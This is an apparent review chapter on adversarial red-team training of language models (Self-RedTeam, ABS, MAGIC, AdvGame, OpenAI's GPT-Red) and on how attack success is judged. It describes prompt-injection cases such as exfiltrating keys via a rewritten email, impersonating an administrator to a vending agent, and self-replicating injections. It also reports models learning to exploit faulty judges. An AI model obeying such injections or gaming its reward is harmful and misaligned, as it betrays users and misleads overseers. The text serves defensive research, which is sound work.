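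The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first four result columns give attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts, and the last gives the average score on five tests of reasoning and mathematics. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without restrictions.

| Model and training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
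| 3B, before training | 28.2% | 94.9% | 24.1% | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| 3B, shared weights (Self-RedTeam) | 23.4% | 88.5% | 15.6% | 60.3% | 67.1% |
| 3B, separate adapters (ABS) | 12.2% | 72.1% | 8.8% | 32.0% | 73.8% |
| 7B, before training | 27.9% | 89.7% | 23.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| 7B, shared weights | 17.8% | 72.6% | 15.6% | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| 7B, separate adapters | 16.9% | 75.6% | 15.6% | 38.3% | 84.7% |
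| 14B, before training | 14.6% | 84.5% | 11.9% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| 14B, shared weights | 11.6% | 66.1% | 5.6% | 46.7% | 87.8% |
| 14B, separate adapters | 13.1% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 44.6% | 87.4% |

Separate adapters were clearly better than shared weights at 3B and about equal at 7B. At 14B, shared weights did better on three of the four sets. They also did better on WildGuardTest's undisguised prompts, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the shared model and 2.2% against ABS. The ABS rate was slightly higher than the 1.7% before training. However, ABS refused more of the harmful requests in another benchmark, StrongREJECT, at every size.

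One possible explanation is that a larger model keeps the roles apart by itself. Another is that a small adapter cannot change a larger model enough. We can't tell which from this experiment, because ABS both separates the roles and trains only about 1 to 3% as many weights as Self-RedTeam, depending on the model. The experiment lacked a control in which both roles share a single adapter. At 3B, updating every weight also damaged the model's reasoning, which adapters largely avoided, so some of the advantage there may have nothing to do with the opponent.

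The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. La Malfa and colleagues trained several versions of ABS and picked a different rank or number of steps for each model size. At 14B, a version saved 25 steps earlier had lower attack success rates on WildGuardTest (11.9%) and HarmBench (8.4%) but a higher one on WildJailbreak (77.9%). These differences are about as large as those between the two methods.

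#### Which attacker is stronger?

If sharing weights weakens the attacker, as the gradient argument predicts, an attacker with its own adapter should write better jailbreaks. La Malfa and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests per match and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Against the untrained 3B model, Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded 18% of the time and ABS's 35%. At 7B, the rates were 9% and 24%. Against the other method's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, while ABS's succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B.

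Random variation in the choice of prompts would rarely produce gaps this large, although each attacker comes from a single training run. The cross-play results don't show whether ABS wins through a stronger attacker, a stronger defender or both. The tests against the untrained model measure the attacker alone, and they support the prediction better than the safety benchmarks do.

The reason for the difference is less clear. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the shared 3B attacker often gave advice about making the prompt more detailed instead of writing a jailbreak. The shared 7B attacker did write jailbreaks, but they were short and poorly disguised. ABS's attacks averaged 233 tokens at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam. At 14B, the two methods' attacks were nearly the same length, at 136 and 122 tokens. Conflicting gradients could produce short,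 careless attacks, but so could the general damage that full fine-tuning did to the 3B model.

#### When training collapses

Separate adapters did not make training reliably stable. With rank 32, the 7B model looked normal after 50 steps. After 100, the attack success rate against it was 80.7% on disguised WildGuardTest prompts and 100% on DAN, and it answered only 3.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The same rank and number of steps had produced the best 3B model. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse as an endless row of exclamation marks. Such output contains nothing harmful, so the high attack success rates probably reflect how the classifier labels broken text.

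ABS saves memory more than time. Training the 14B model took five hours on three H200 GPUs, or 15 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four H200s, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours.

### Two full models

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also attribute conflicting gradients to shared weights, but they trained a complete model for each role. They could therefore prepare the attacker separately, which helped because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. They first trained it on 8,800 harmful prompts disguised using 20 strategies, such as role play and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning that led from each plain request to its disguised version. They also trained the attacker on 20,000 disguised harmless prompts. In a shared model, this training would have changed the defender too.

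The two models then take turns training, each for 15 steps while the other is frozen. The model in training writes four versions of its move, and an algorithm called GRPO scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. MAGIC uses separate weights for the attacker and defender but keeps their rewards opposite, except for a bonus the attacker earns for using the right format.

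Wen and colleagues also strengthen Liu and colleagues' safety theorem to rule out even occasional unsafe responses. Their version uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives only responses with the highest available reward, even to prompts the attacker never sends. Since a refusal never scores below zero, every response the defender might give is safe. This also excludes a defender that always refuses, as long as helping with some prompt scores higher. But the proof doesn't use the attacker. The theorem assumes a perfect defender and concludes that it is safe, and training is no more certain to reach this equilibrium than the weaker one.

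On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC did much better than Self-RedTeam on fixed prompts and moderately better against attack programs:

| Test | Judge | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
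| GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Qwen3Guard was also the referee in MAGIC's training, while the Self-RedTeam model had trained with WildGuard, so MAGIC had an advantage in the first two rows. Neither model was trained with GPT-4o, and MAGIC's lead shrank to between 4 and 12 points when GPT-4o was the judge. The attacks differ as well, so the judge may not explain the whole change. When Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam with Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard, they found only a small benefit, with attack success on disguised WildGuardTest prompts falling from 17.9% to 15.6%.

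At 14B, MAGIC kept the lead over Self-RedTeam that ABS had lost. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against MAGIC and 40.2% against Self-RedTeam. This fits the idea that ABS's adapters were too small for the larger model. But MAGIC's 14B defender became less useful after training. The share of XSTest's harmless questions it answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers with those of a reference model, its win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, while Self-RedTeam's rose to 42.5%.

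Unexpectedly, full co-training did not give the lowest attack success rate in MAGIC's ablations on the 7B model. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. However, that defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 94.5%, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5% instead of 33.2%. Skipping the attacker's preparation had a similar effect, lowering attack success to 8.0% and the share of disguised harmless prompts answered from 96.8% to 87.6%. Training against a capable, adapting attacker apparently made the defender refuse more selectively. None of these variants put both roles in one model, so the ablations don't show how much of MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam comes from separate weights.

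### Why the players' interests may not be opposite

AdvGame, the method Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, drops both shared weights and opposite rewards. Its defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. Deflecting means engaging with the topic and offering safe, related information, so a bare refusal counts as a weak deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that opposite rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker would win merely by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither compliance nor deflection.

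They instead swap the two goals. On a harmful request, the attacker earns its reward when the defender complies. On a harmless one, it earns its reward when the defender deflects. The attacker then has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a judge scores responses to a harmless request from 0 to 10 for compliance and, separately, for deflection:

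| Response | Defender's reward (compliance) | Attacker's reward if opposite | Attacker's reward if swapped (deflection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gibberish is the attacker's best result under opposite rewards, but under swapped rewards it is worth no more to the attacker than a helpful answer. The players' rewards still conflict on every readable response, but neither player gains from an unreadable one.

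The argument is convincing for a judge that grades quality, but less so for Self-RedTeam, where an attacker that provoked gibberish on a harmless prompt would lose if the classifier labelled the gibberish harmless and not a refusal. The collapse of the ABS model suggests that classifiers do not label broken text so predictably, so the argument may still partly apply. Paulus and colleagues report no run of AdvGame with opposite rewards, so they have not measured how much the swap helps.

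#### Learning from comparisons

AdvGame also changes the form of the reward. Language models are poor at giving a single response a consistent score but better at choosing between two. AdvGame's judge therefore sees two responses together and picks a winner. To connect these choices with rewards, Paulus and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

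$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(y'))}}$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance. Training never needs the value of $R$. Write $y^+$ for the winner, $y^-$ for the loser and $\pi_0$ for the model before training. The defender minimises the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

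Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta=0.1$. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises above its value in the original model. The attacker has the same kind of loss, with pairs of prompts instead of pairs of responses.

One training step runs as follows:

1. The attacker disguises a harmful or harmless seed prompt in two ways.
2. A judging model checks that each version keeps the seed's meaning. A version that does not will lose to one that does, and if neither does, the step skips the seed.
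3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful version, without seeing the seed.
4. The judge picks the better response in each pair, and the defender learns from these choices.
5. The judge compares the two winning responses to see which prompt came closer to the attacker's goal, and the attacker learns from that choice.
6. Both models update at once.

In step 5, the attacker trains against the defender's better response to each prompt, which makes its opponent slightly stronger than the current defender. The texts in steps 1 and 3 come from versions of the two models that use a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights. These averaged models are also the final product.

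#### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues trained one Qwen and one Llama defender. The Llama attacker had to start from a copy modified not to refuse requests, because the ordinary version would not write attacks. Self-RedTeam's figures for Llama come from a model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the published code. The first five rows of the table are attack success rates. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's on difficult questions.

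| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR (adaptive) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
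| GCG (adaptive) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 33.6% | 13.6% | 41.0% |

AdvGame's advantage is largest against readable attacks, including adaptive ones. It has almost no advantage against GCG, which appends strings of meaningless characters, as expected given that AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language. On Arena-Hard, both defenders improved on the original models, probably in part because the training rewards engaging with the user. GPT-4o judged whether responses were harmful, not whether they were refusals, which favors a defender trained to deflect.

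The Llama defender has a serious drawback: it failed to answer 30% of disguised harmless prompts, although it did better than the original model on XSTest's plainly worded ones, at 88.0% against 84.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to invent the difficult harmless prompts that would have taught the defender to answer them. Self-RedTeam had the same problem when they ran it, but Liu and colleagues had reported that their own Llama model answered 93.6% of such prompts. The comparison on Llama may therefore understate Self-RedTeam's usefulness.

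AdvGame's attacker has its own weights, so it can be reused. Given ten attempts per request, it broke the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, more than PAIR or TAP did. It broke the trained defender on 11.3%.

#### Which changes produced the improvement?

Some of AdvGame's lead may come from its budget. Each run could use 16 H200 chips for up to 48 hours, or 768 chip-hours, roughly 50 to 100 times as much as a typical Self-RedTeam run. Within AdvGame, the ablations on Qwen compare the other ingredients:

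| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It has separate weights and swapped rewards but learns from scores instead of comparisons. It halved attack success on WildJailbreak and made little difference on the other two sets. Most of the remaining gain came with comparisons and running averages, and removing either one from the full method worsened results more than stopping the attacker from improving. But running averages do not help in every setup. When Paulus and colleagues added them to the GRPO version,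 attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22.3% to 55.6%.

The case for separate weights and swapped rewards is therefore plausible, but the evidence is indirect and all from small open models. ABS reports safety results for Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but attacker comparisons only for those with 3 and 7 billion. MAGIC's models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and AdvGame's have 7 and 8 billion. ABS's advantage over shared weights disappeared within this range, so extrapolating to models many times larger would be risky. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red against a population of separate defenders, so separation is at least workable in a production setting.

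## How was the game used to train a production model?

OpenAI used the game to train GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026 whose flagship is called Sol. It first trained GPT‑Red, the attacker, against a varied group of research defenders. It then stopped training GPT‑Red and used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. According to OpenAI's technical paper, training GPT‑Red took roughly as much compute as the company's reinforcement learning for its recent production models, and was the largest documented safety training run.

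### What the attacker may change

Most of the training environments began as ordinary tasks for AI agents, such as researching a question on the web or repairing code. During the task, the agent opens material from an outside source, part of which GPT‑Red can edit beforehand. Each environment has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls, what it knows and what counts as success. GPT‑Red may change one tool response, such as an email or a search result, or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files, such as the one containing a user's standing instructions for the agent. Without these limits, GPT‑Red could win by changing things that no real outsider can reach, and the defender would learn little of use.

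Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's emails, and GPT‑Red's goal is to make the agent send a secret access key to an outside server. GPT‑Red sees the user's request and the original text of one email, whose body it may rewrite. It can try a limited number of drafts on the agent and see the results, sometimes including everything the agent did in response. It then submits a final version. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the threat model, and an invalid attack receives no reward. The environment discards the trial runs, inserts the final email and lets the agent continue.

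The trial runs help the attacker a lot. OpenAI used an attacker with no special training to compare drafts that built on earlier reactions with the same number of independent drafts. The drafts that built on earlier reactions succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of attempts.

### Why the defender must finish its task

In the email example, GPT‑Red earns its reward if the agent sends the key. The agent, as defender, earns its reward only if it keeps the key private and delivers the summary. Requiring the summary discourages blanket refusal, as does Self-RedTeam's penalty for refusing harmless prompts. If the agent refused to read any email, neither side would earn a reward, so the game is not zero-sum. The requirement also trains the agent to use the legitimate contents of the email while disregarding the instruction hidden in it.

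Some environments use direct prompt injection, in which the attacker typically writes the user's message and tries to make the model break a rule set by the developer, such as never revealing a PIN. Programs can check whether the model followed many of these rules, and the two sides' rewards are often exactly opposite. Other environments use jailbreaks, and a judging model scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

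### Many defenders instead of one

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others. All nine had frozen weights, so this result supports using varied opponents, whether or not they adapt.

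In a smaller co-training run, the attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender, and were more likely to keep repeating one strategy.

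For the full run, OpenAI started GPT‑Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and had it attack a range of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper describes the defenders as learning alongside the attacker, but it is unclear how many of them did so in this run. GPT‑Red has its own weights, which OpenAI does not release.

### How strong is the finished attacker?

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT‑Red had not trained on any of them. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

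GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it. When it could test drafts on the target, it improved a lot but still did much worse than GPT‑Red. GPT‑Red's lead over the humans therefore comes partly from trial and error and partly from its training. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals, and OpenAI cautions that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT‑Red would not consider.

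OpenAI also tried GPT‑Red on a live AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT‑Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It used invented metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. This is good evidence that attacks can transfer from a simulation to a working product, but OpenAI describes the simulation as a close copy, which an outside attacker might not have.

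In a third test, GPT‑Red tried to steal data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten scenarios held out of its training. It could attack them in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. OpenAI ran GPT‑Red and a GPT-5.5 without GPT‑Red's training three times each. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT‑Red solved harder ones. The size of this lead is uncertain because the test used only ten scenarios, all against one agent.

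### How well does GPT-5.6 resist?

OpenAI reports that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.5. Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, or one in 2,000.

Other tests gave much higher failure rates:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
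|---|---|
| Human-written indirect injections from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| Direct injections by GPT‑Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT‑Red | 3.8% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Known indirect injections through search and function calls | 9.0% |
| Indirect injections chosen as especially hard or unfamiliar | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row covers several held-out sets. OpenAI ranked GPT‑Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. These sets overstate the danger of a typical attack because OpenAI picked some of the attacks for their past success, though a determined attacker would pick attacks the same way.

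Even so, the improvement over older models is large. Injections that imitate a model's reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts, succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the known injections through search and function calls succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 30.3% against GPT-5.4.

The rates for GPT‑Red's attacks are per query, not per scenario. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at 3.8%, many injections would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, fifteen would give a 44% chance of at least one success. But attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower that chance.

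#### Back-and-forth conversation

GPT‑Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks that unfold over several turns. In the system card's tests of GPT-5.6, GPT‑Red controlled only a single message. A separate test used jailbreaks that adapt during a conversation, which OpenAI had developed from internal red-teaming. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats the result as provisional because it was still revising the test, but the lack of progress is what one would expect if training against single-message injections does little for longer conversations.

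### How much came from the game?

The six-fold improvement doesn't measure the effect of GPT‑Red alone, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways and GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT‑Red's precursors. (According to OpenAI's paper, this training began with GPT-5.2, but according to its announcement, it began with GPT-5.3.) GPT-5.1 was trained without such attacks, but it differs from GPT-5.6 even more in other ways. Training two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on GPT‑Red's attacks and one on a fixed set from another source, would isolate GPT‑Red's effect, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

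The closest comparison in the paper is a small experiment that trained defenders against three attackers: a model with frozen weights, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned during play. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to held-out direct injections. This result favours co-training over frozen opponents, but the experiment's frozen attackers had never been trained to attack, whereas GPT-5.6 faced an attacker that was frozen after extensive training.

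In Qi and colleagues' experiments with a guard model, training on a fixed set of attacks from the finished attacker produced nearly half the benefit of the full game. If the same held for GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have gained more by letting GPT-Red continue to adapt while GPT-5.6 trained. But a guard model is a much simpler target, so the proportion may be quite different. OpenAI gets some of the benefit of adaptation from one release to the next. It trains a model on the current attacker's injections, then uses that more resistant model as an opponent for the next attacker. This resembles slow alternating rounds, except that the attacker also learns between rounds.

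### Did the gains last?

The attacker continued to find new problems. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a class of injection that GPT‑Red discovered in June 2026 and OpenAI disclosed in September. The injection makes an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output, such as an outgoing email or a file, where another agent might read it. The targets were GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its examples show one agent making a copy, not the injection spreading from agent to agent. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT‑Red's training goals so that future models can learn to resist it.

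GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used the same method on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and the rate for direct injections fell to 0.01%. OpenAI also retired the older tests of known injections because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 prompt-injection competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 27.0% chance of at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. That is about a three-fold reduction, compared with eighteen-fold on OpenAI's own test. The two tests count success differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply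 a drop from 44% to 3% over 15 attempts, which is still fourteen-fold. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT‑Red, so they improve most on the kinds of attack that GPT‑Red produces. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the improvement it found.

The remaining 8.5% is consistent with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

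Astra also did better than earlier models against jailbreaks spread over several turns, where GPT-5.6 had made no progress. The attackers in that test were quite different from those used in training, so the improvement extends beyond the opponents Astra trained against. The system card credits new robustness training in general and does not separate GPT‑Red's contribution.

Some of the progress on jailbreaks did not last. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for the next release. In it, OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. OpenAI does not say in the quoted passage whether resistance to prompt injection also fell.

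## Who decides whether an attack has succeeded?

A falling attack success rate is only as trustworthy as the method used to judge each attack. Attacks on software can be checked by running them and observing what happens. But when an attack tries to make a language model produce harmful text, a classifier or another model has to judge the reply, and both the attacker and the defender can learn to exploit its errors.

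### Running the attack

A completed exploit, such as one that makes a program write a file outside the permitted folder, is close to proof that a flaw exists. The exploit could still be fake, so Iranmanesh and colleagues accept an exploit only if it uses a real entry point of the program and demonstrates the harmful effect, rather than merely asserting success.

A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one, because the attacker may have looked in the wrong place. In four of P2PATCH's 101 runs, the attacker found another exploit in the last permitted round, so the search ended only because the budget ran out. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the usual checks, which replay old exploits and rerun the project's tests, as "complete but not sound", meaning that they accept correct patches but also patches that leave the flaw reachable by another path.

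A patch can also stop the exploit but damage the program in a way that the existing tests don't detect. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP, where a function that lists the values between two endpoints crashed on certain mixed inputs. Two patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. The developers' patch still let users combine a number with a numeral stored as text, as PHP intends, but the other patch rejected that combination with an error. Only a test that the developers had added with their fix detected the difference. Le and colleagues collected such tests for 112 bugs in 84 projects and found that newer models were only marginally better at passing them.

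Judging attacks by running them tends to produce false negatives rather than false positives. An attacker scored this way gains nothing by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, which is why Pahwa and colleagues ran real exploits to score their code-writing attacker.

### Judging a reply

A jailbreak usually produces nothing that can be run to test whether it worked. Early studies searched the model's reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that followed a scoring rubric. Presumably many of the replies contained neither a recognisable refusal nor any useful harmful content.

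Model judges are better, but their accuracy varies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It still flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the replies in the second set correctly. Its flags were less reliable than this suggests, because only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes. Mu's figures imply that 30 of the 85 replies it flagged were failed attacks.

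#### When false successes outnumber real ones

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 truly succeed. A judge flags all 20, but also 3% of the 980 harmless replies, or about 29. The reported success rate is then 4.9% instead of 2%, and about 60% of the attacker's rewards are for harmless replies. A 3% false positive rate is optimistic, since even JADES had a higher rate in Mu's tests.

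More generally, if $s$ is the true success rate and $f$ the judge's false positive rate, the share of flagged attacks that are real is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)f}$$

as long as the judge misses no real successes. With $f$ at 3%, this share falls as the defence improves:

| True successes in 1,000 attempts | False successes | Share of flagged attacks that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18 | 96% |
| 100 | 27 | 79% |
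| 20 | 29 | 40% |
| 5 | 30 | 14% |

As a defence improves, a larger share of the successes reported by the same judge will therefore be false. Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If the judge's errors were independent, it would have a 95% chance of marking at least one of 100 harmless replies to the same request as a success.

These figures apply to an attacker that has not yet adapted to the judge. Suppose it then finds a style of prompt that produces only harmless replies, but the judge flags 30% of them as harmful because they contain alarming words. The new style earns about six times as much reward as the old attacks, so training favours it. The reported success rate rises to 30% while the true rate falls to zero. The defender learns to avoid alarming words in harmless replies, which does not improve safety. It can also exploit the judge by giving harmful replies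 that the judge fails to recognise.

#### Does this happen in practice?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the largest check against human judgement, with 6,642 labelled replies to attacks. One automatic judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, benefited most from such errors. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false positives.

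The paper also concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests, but its method exaggerates how poorly they perform. The accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, all of which one judge had already flagged as harmful. A second judge with similar tendencies would flag them all and score 50%, however well it did on ordinary refusals. The 22% figure is more relevant to a game, because the attacker earns its reward from flagged replies.

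Other experiments show models learning to exploit a scoring rule. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker trained against a prompt-injection defence could choose both the target phrase and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat a string many times, which makes language models likely to echo it. This scored well but revealed nothing about the defence. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a deliberately faulty judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A model in training began to exploit the fault at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. In another run against the same judge, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts, too few to learn the exploit.

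Attackers do not always exploit the judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports no significant examples of exploitation when the attacker had many goals, each with its own judging rubric. In early experiments with one goal and one fixed detector, exploitation was more common and the attacks were simpler. The trained attacker also did better than the original model on unfamiliar goals when fixed detectors scored the results instead of the rubrics, so its improvement did not depend on a single scoring method.

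### Does a denser reward help?

A verdict of success or failure also gives the attacker little to learn from when successes are rare. Under GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. In the worked example, the judge would flag none of the attempts in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore use a graded reward. GPT-4.1 rates each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the attacker's aim ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attacker earns

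$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A refusal with $a=0$ earns nothing, while a partial success with ratings of 6, 3 and 5 earns 0.24, so the attacker gets credit for progress. But the formula can also reward harmless replies. If the judge rates a reply as fully on topic and very detailed but not at all harmful, the attacker earns 0.5. The defender's reward on a harmful request is 1 minus the attacker's, so the defender would earn only 0.5 instead of 1 for the same reply.

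Another score measures whether the attacker's prompt stays faithful to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. Some fixed rules override the judge. For example, the defender receives no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because it could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages. The algorithm normalises each score separately before adding them, so that a score with little variation still affects the total.

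All the training runs were stable, although Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in their own game. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed parts of the method and ran each version three times. Without separate normalisation, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, and its standard deviation across runs rose from 5.4 to 14.9 points. With so few runs, chance would produce a difference in spread this large nearly a quarter of the time. More importantly, no version replaced the graded reward with a simple verdict, so the experiment shows that training with a graded reward can be stable, but not that the reward made it stable. The graded reward also did not keep the attacks varied, since the attacker came to rely mostly on fictional thrillers and crime novels.

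A graded score also misses whatever the judge fails to detect. AdvGame uses pairwise comparisons so that the judge doesn't have to give absolute scores, but these comparisons have the same problem.

### Training the evaluator as a third player

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train the judge along with the attacker and defender. All three start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, but each has its own weights. The method updates them in turn:

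1. The attacker trains for 200 steps. It disguises plain harmful requests, using nine techniques as examples, and sends them to the current defender and to other models. Its reward depends on the evaluator's verdicts, with a bonus for keeping the request's meaning and a penalty for resembling earlier successful attacks.
2. The defender trains for 50 steps on prompts from the latest attacker, with the evaluator's verdicts as its reward.
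3. The evaluator trains for 50 steps on prompts and replies collected during play.

The cycle then repeats with the updated models. It needs only 200 requests from HarmBench as initial data. Combining each request with each of the nine techniques gives 1,800 starting prompts.

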